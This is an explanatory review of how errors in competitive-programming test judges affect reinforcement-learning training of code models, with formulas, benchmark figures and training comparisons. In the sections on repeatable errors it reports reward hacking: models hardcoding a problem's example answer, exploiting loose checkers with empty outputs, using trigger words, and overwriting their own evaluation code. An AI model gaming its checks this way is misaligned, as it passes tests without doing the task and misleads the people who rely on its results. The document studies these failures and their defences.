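Two benchmarks from 2025 compare models with people at writing tests. *Can LLMs Generate Reliable Test Case Generators?*, by Cao, Chen and colleagues, introduces TCGBench, in which a model must write a generator for valid inputs, and then one that exposes the bug in a particular human-written program. Most models could do the first task, but even the reasoning model o3-mini was far worse than people at the second. On TestCase-Eval, the Codeforces benchmark by Yang and colleagues, models were also well behind human experts at finding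 inputs that make a particular program fail.

Newer models may be better at this. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.83% of its targets in the *CodeHacker* experiments, but the targets were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Generating tests in a pipeline is also easier than hacking, because a pipeline can produce many tests and no particular one has to break a given program.

### Errors in the labels

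All of these scores depend on the official verdicts, some of which are wrong. The random tests mentioned earlier found bugs in at least 0.56% of accepted programs, so even a perfect judge would probably score slightly below 100%.

Programs that no longer run properly may be a larger source of error. *CodeContests-O* discarded every submission that didn't compile or run on the public tests, and every submission labelled correct that gave a wrong answer on them. This left an average of 309 correct and 594 wrong submissions per problem, compared with 373 and 734 in CodeContests+, which has almost the same problems.

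It is unlikely that 17% of the accepted programs were wrong, because a contest wouldn't normally accept a program that fails the public tests. Many of the failing programs probably depend on an old compiler or language version. Others may have printed a valid answer that differs from the stored one, if the filter compared outputs exactly.

The sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted code, also affects the result. Fu and colleagues tested two sandboxes on 8,234 CodeContests problems, using the problems' basic public tests. In the widely used Firejail, 6,851 problems passed, and in their own sandbox 7,058 did, so at least 14% failed in each.

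If an evaluation includes correct programs that can't run in its environment, it counts their failures as errors by the tests. If a tenth of the correct submissions fail this way, no set of tests can have a false negative rate below 10%. This may be one reason AutoCode's false negative rate was 14.1% on old human submissions but only 1.2% on new programs. The problem affects all the datasets in a comparison, so it is a weaker explanation for the differences between them.

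Wrong labels can also make a judge look better than it is. If a dataset reuses some of the contest's own tests, it will accept many of the buggy programs that the contest accepted, and the experiment will count each acceptance as correct.

Researchers could separate some of these errors by comparing several judges' verdicts on the same submission. If only one dataset's tests reject a supposedly correct program, those tests are probably wrong. If every dataset's tests reject it, the program probably has a bug or can't run in that environment, and running it on the public tests would help tell which. Zhou and colleagues ran five sets of tests on the same 97,994 correct submissions, so their data would allow this comparison.

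## What does a faulty judge do to a model trained on it?

As the first section showed, a judge's precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct, falls when few of the submissions are correct. During training, it is the share of rewards that go to correct programs. If a share $p$ of the model's programs are correct, and $T$ and $F$ are the judge's true and false positive rates, it equals

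$$\frac{Tp}{Tp + F(1-p)}$$

If the model solves its problems 10% of the time, 1,000 programs include 100 correct ones. With the rates that Zhou and colleagues measured for CodeContests+, the judge rewards 68 of those and 77 of the 900 wrong ones, so more than half of the rewards are mistakes. The table gives the share of rewarded programs that are correct for all five sets of tests they measured, at three solve rates:

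| Tests | Solve rate 1% | Solve rate 10% | Solve rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 7% | 44% | 87% |
| TACO | 6% | 41% | 86% |
| HardTests | 6% | 41% | 86% |
| CodeContests+ | 7% | 47% | 89% |
| AutoCode | 19% | 72% | 96% |

The false positive rate matters most when the solve rate is low. *CodeHacker* reports a true positive rate of 96.6% and a false positive rate of 16.0% for CodeContests+ on problems that need a checker. At a solve rate of 10%, these rates mean that only 40% of accepted solutions are correct. Adding the hacks raises this to 73%.

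Precision falls in the same way for the weakest model that He and colleagues tested. With TACO's tests, it drops from 96% on the easiest problems to 18% on the hardest, and with HardTests it drops from 95% to 56%. A weak model therefore gets its least reliable rewards on hard problems.

### How errors change the speed of learning

A model can improve even when most of the programs it is rewarded for are wrong. With the CodeContests+ rates, a correct program is eight times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one, so training makes correct programs more common on average.

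Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out how fast this happens. Let $q = Tp + F(1-p)$ be the share of all programs that earn the reward, and $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large GRPO group, each rewarded program gets a push of $(1-q)/\sigma$ and each of the others gets $-q/\sigma$. A correct program earns the reward with probability $T$, so its average push is $(T-q)/\sigma$. The average push for a wrong program is $(F-q)/\sigma$. The difference between the two is

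$$\frac{T-F}{\sigma}$$

The numerator $T-F$ is called Youden's index, or $J$. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. If it is negative, training makes wrong programs more common. Zhou and colleagues' rates give 0.46 for CodeContests, 0.60 for CodeContests+ and 0.82 for AutoCode. At a solve rate of 10%, the difference in push is respectively 42%, 51% and 76% of what a perfect judge would produce.

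Rad and colleagues conclude that as long as $J$ is positive, the judge's errors slow learning but don't change the final result. This assumes unlimited training and a judge with one error rate for all correct programs and another for all wrong ones.

False negatives especially slow the last stage of learning. Suppose 15 of 16 programs are correct. If the judge makes no mistakes, the one wrong program gets a push of −3.87. If the judge also rejects five of the correct programs, all six failures get −1.29, so the wrong program is pushed down only a third as hard, and five correct programs are pushed down equally hard. Rad and colleagues calculate that, once training is long enough, doubling its length cuts the remaining share of wrong programs to a quarter of its previous value if the judge has no false negatives, but only to half if it has some.

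False positives do the most damage on problems that the model can't solve. With a perfect judge, all 16 of the model's programs fail and the model doesn't change. A judge that accepts 8.6% of wrong programs at random will accept at least one of the 16 in 76% of such groups, and one that accepts 3.7% will do so in 45%. If only one program passes and it is wrong, it still gets the strongest push, +3.87, compared with +1.73 for each program when four of the 16 pass.

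### Two faults with the same error rate

In the first section's example, each of a problem's 100 tests had a 1% chance of wrongly failing a correct program. Two different faults fit this description, and under either one, 37% of correct programs receive a reward.

If the failures are random, like timeouts on a crowded machine, at least one program in a group with four correct ones earns the reward 84% of the time. The model therefore still learns from nearly every problem, but more slowly.

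Alternatively, one stored answer in 100 may be wrong. Then 63% of the problems have at least one wrong answer, and their judges reject every correct program, while judging on the other 37% is correct. The model usually learns nothing from the broken problems, because all programs in a problem's group get the same reward, though a program that shares the mistake in the stored answers could still pass. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on errors in automatic rewards, reports that the training algorithm DAPO filters out such groups. The fault then mainly wastes computing time and reduces the number of useful problems.

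Neither fault trains the model to write wrong programs. This may be why the original CodeContests is usable for training even though about 40% of its problems reject almost every program.

### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested their prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on Python programming tasks for two passes over the data. They flipped some of the rewards at random. Averaged over repeated runs, accuracy on held-out problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

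The errors still lowered scores within this fixed amount of training. Gupta and Joshi report 20.8 with clean rewards and, at $J = 0.3$, 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. The formula gives a reason for the gap between the last two. At a solve rate of 10%, a judge with $T = 0.5$ and $F = 0.2$ produces a difference in push of 0.71, while one with $T = 0.8$ and $F = 0.5$ produces 0.60, because rewarding many wrong programs increases $\sigma$.

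Results from other groups also suggest that models tolerate a lot of random error, within limits. The survey describes these:

- Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. The model still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on a standard test, compared with 75.85% without errors. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when they reversed 30%.
- Plesner and colleagues used unit tests as the reward. Reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of groups cost at most 2 points, but flipping 10% of individual rewards cost 3.0 to 4.7 points.

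Plesner and colleagues found, surprisingly, that the more frequent errors did less harm. A likely reason is that if every program in a group fails, reversing all the rewards leaves them equal, so the model doesn't change. Flipping individual rewards at a rate of 10% would reward at least one wrong program in 81% of such groups of 16.

Natural errors can also be harmless. The survey reports an experiment with leaky unit tests, which let some wrong programs through. The errors inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20. False negatives did clearer harm in a mathematics experiment, where repairing them raised the final score from 51.82 to 54.46.

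In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) use estimates of the two error rates to correct the training signal inside GRPO. They report better results with both artificial and real errors. They also use an appeals mechanism to estimate the false negative rate during training. A correction like this can restore the signal's average strength, but it can't identify which accepted programs are wrong.

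### Errors that a model can repeat

A judge's error is much more dangerous when the model can trigger it on purpose, or at least every time it writes the same kind of program. Suppose the tests for the task-ordering problem never shuffle the task numbers, so they accept a program that prints 1 to n. In a group of 16 programs, two use the textbook method, five print 1 to n, and nine fail. All seven accepted programs get the same normalized reward of +1.13.

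This judge accepts every correct program and 36% of the wrong ones, so its $J$ is 0.64, better than for CodeContests+. But its errors aren't random, because it rewards the same wrong program in every group. Rad and colleagues show that when several kinds of correct program earn the same reward, the kind that is most common at the start crowds out the others. Their calculation uses only the rewards, so it also applies to a wrong program that always passes. Here the program that prints 1 to n started out more common than the textbook method, so it would crowd it out.

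Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which models trained on arithmetic tasks with a judge that wrongly accepted any answer containing a certain trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for clean training. When it was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The models did not learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how much the trigger improved a model's chance of reward and on how often the model used it before training.

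Fu and colleagues show a program of this kind for a contest problem. The problem gives a circular list of numbers and asks for the fewest numbers that must be added to meet certain conditions. Its only public test was the example printed in the statement. If the input is that example, the program prints the answer from the statement. For any other input it prints zeros. A comment in the code describes this part as "blatantly wrong but concise". Fu and colleagues therefore removed problems whose only public test appears in the statement. They don't report how often their models wrote such programs.

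Hidden tests prevent this trick because the program can't recognise an input that the model has never seen, but a model can still exploit a loose checker. If the checker accepts an empty output or `nan`, the model can earn rewards with the same output on many problems. The machine-written checkers that Zheng and colleagues tested accepted more than a tenth of wrong submissions, though nobody has shown how many of those errors a model could exploit.

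The closest documented cases come from outside programming contests, and Gupta and Joshi collect several:

- In a set of logic puzzles, the checker looked only at the labels a model predicted for given examples, not at whether it had found the rule behind them. Trained models learned to list the labels, in one case on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. The score from the checker and the true score drifted apart after about 250 steps.
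- When a language model judged answers to mathematics problems, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. The model settled on them within about 170 steps.
- When programs could overwrite the code that evaluated them, one small model ended up doing so 99.9% of the time and solved 1.2% of its tasks.

A contest judge can rule out the last case by isolating the submission. Fu and colleagues' sandbox runs each program without administrator rights or network access and lets it write only to its own working directory. The stored answers must also be somewhere the program can't read.

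Tests with only small inputs act like a loose checker, because they always accept brute force. Training on them can therefore make brute force more common on any problem where it is easier to write than the intended method. Zheng and colleagues and Fu and colleagues report only the share of problems solved, so their experiments can't show whether better tests made the models' programs faster.

### Training the same model with a better judge

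The most direct evidence comes from training two copies of a model with different judges and comparing their scores on LiveCodeBench. Each score below is the chance that a single attempt solves a problem, unless marked otherwise in the table.

| Experiment | Model and algorithm | Judges compared | Weaker judge | Better judge | Did only the judge change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, 1,200 problems | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Exact match, checkers | 27.24% | 33.15% | Yes |
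| Zheng and colleagues, 26,000 problems | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Exact match, checkers | 37.19% | 38.17% | Yes |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, GRPO | TACO, HardTests | 36.95% | 39.42% | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues, medium problems | Qwen2.5-32B, DAPO | CodeContests, CodeContests+ | 78.6% | 81.2% | Unclear |
| Fu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, DAPO | TACO, Klear-CodeTest | 57.3% | 59.1% | No |
| *CodeHacker* | Qwen3-4B, DAPO | CodeContests+, the same with hacks and repairs | 43.9% | 46.7% | Unclear |

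The largest gain, 5.9 points, comes from the ScaleBox experiment. Its 1,200 problems, described earlier, are close to a worst case for exact match because their reference solutions fail it. The untrained model scored 25.09%. Training with exact match added about 2 points, and training with checkers added about 8.

When the model trained on all 26,000 problems, most of which don't need a checker, the gain shrank to 1 point. The test set has 279 problems with four attempts each, so the difference is about 11 programs out of 1,116. On a later set of 170 problems, the gain was 1.9 points, or 13 programs out of 680. The amount of data mattered more than the judge in this experiment, since the model trained on 26,000 problems with exact match beat the one trained on 1,200 with checkers.

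LiveCodeBench may also understate the benefit of checkers. It has no problems with several right answers, so it can only measure whether training on such problems helps with other kinds.

He et al. trained Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 problems that appear in both TACO and HardTests, changing only the tests between runs. They evaluated the best version of each model from the first 100 training steps on 105 problems. The untrained model scored 38.48%. Training with TACO's tests made it slightly worse, and training with HardTests made it slightly better. The gap was wider when the models had ten attempts per problem. The model trained with TACO's tests then solved 60 of the 105 problems, the one trained with HardTests solved 68, and the untrained model solved 59.

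Another experiment in the same paper hints at how much such scores vary by chance. He and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on its own answers to 4,989 problems, using HardTests to sort the answers into correct and incorrect ones:

| Answers used for fine-tuning | Solved in one attempt | Solved in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.48% | 56.19% |
| Incorrect only | 34.00% | 54.92% |
| Chosen at random | 32.75% | 57.14% |
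| Correct only | 36.00% | 60.00% |

The random set contains both correct and incorrect answers, so the model trained on it should score between the other two. On single attempts, it scored 1.25 points below the model trained only on incorrect answers. Differences of this size can probably arise by chance, and the model trained on TACO scored only 1.5 points below the untrained model.

Wang and colleagues used a much larger model, with 32 billion parameters, and first fine-tuned it on examples of reasoning. They averaged results over 15 answers per problem. Besides the gain on medium problems, accuracy rose from 95.8% to 96.5% on easy problems and from 32.9% to 34.0% on hard ones. They write at one point that both runs used the same problems, but elsewhere they name the high-quality subset, CodeContests+HQ, as the training set for the run with the new tests. If the runs used different problems,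 part of the gain may come from better problems rather than better judging.

The two models in the experiment by Fu and colleagues could have trained on different problems, because the team filtered the problems separately with each set of tests. For each set, they had Qwen3-4B attempt the problems, dropped those it never solved, and kept 3,000. The untrained model scored 54.1%, and training added 3.2 points with the older tests and 5.0 with the new ones. The paper doesn't make clear whether both runs used the same sandbox.

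*CodeHacker* reports its results only by difficulty, but the percentages correspond to whole numbers of problems, so the totals can be recovered:

| Training | Easy (67 problems) | Medium (68) | Hard (152) | All (287) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 43 | 18 | 122 |
| CodeContests+ | 63 | 40 | 23 | 126 |
| With hacks and repairs | 63 | 45 | 26 | 134 |

The model solved four more problems after ordinary training than with no training, and another eight after training with the improved judge. On medium problems, training with CodeContests+ made the model worse. With five attempts per problem, it solved 153 problems with no training, 157 after ordinary training and 163 after training with the improved judge. The new dataset adds hacks but also repairs some validators and checkers, so the experiment doesn't show how much the hacks contributed. The paper doesn't state whether the two training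 runs used the same problems.

*CodeContests-O* reports the largest figure, a 9.52% improvement for Qwen2.5-7B, but its abstract doesn't specify the baseline or whether the gain is relative or in percentage points. If the baseline is the untrained model, the figure mostly measures the effect of training itself. In the ScaleBox experiment, training on 26,000 problems with exact match alone raised the score by 12 points.

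None of the results in the first table comes with repeated runs, and in each case the researchers tested a judge they had built. If the scores of identical runs varied with a standard deviation of 1 point, one run with each judge would be enough to detect the 5.9-point gain on the 1,200 problems, but detecting a true gain of 1 point four times out of five would take about 16 runs with each judge.
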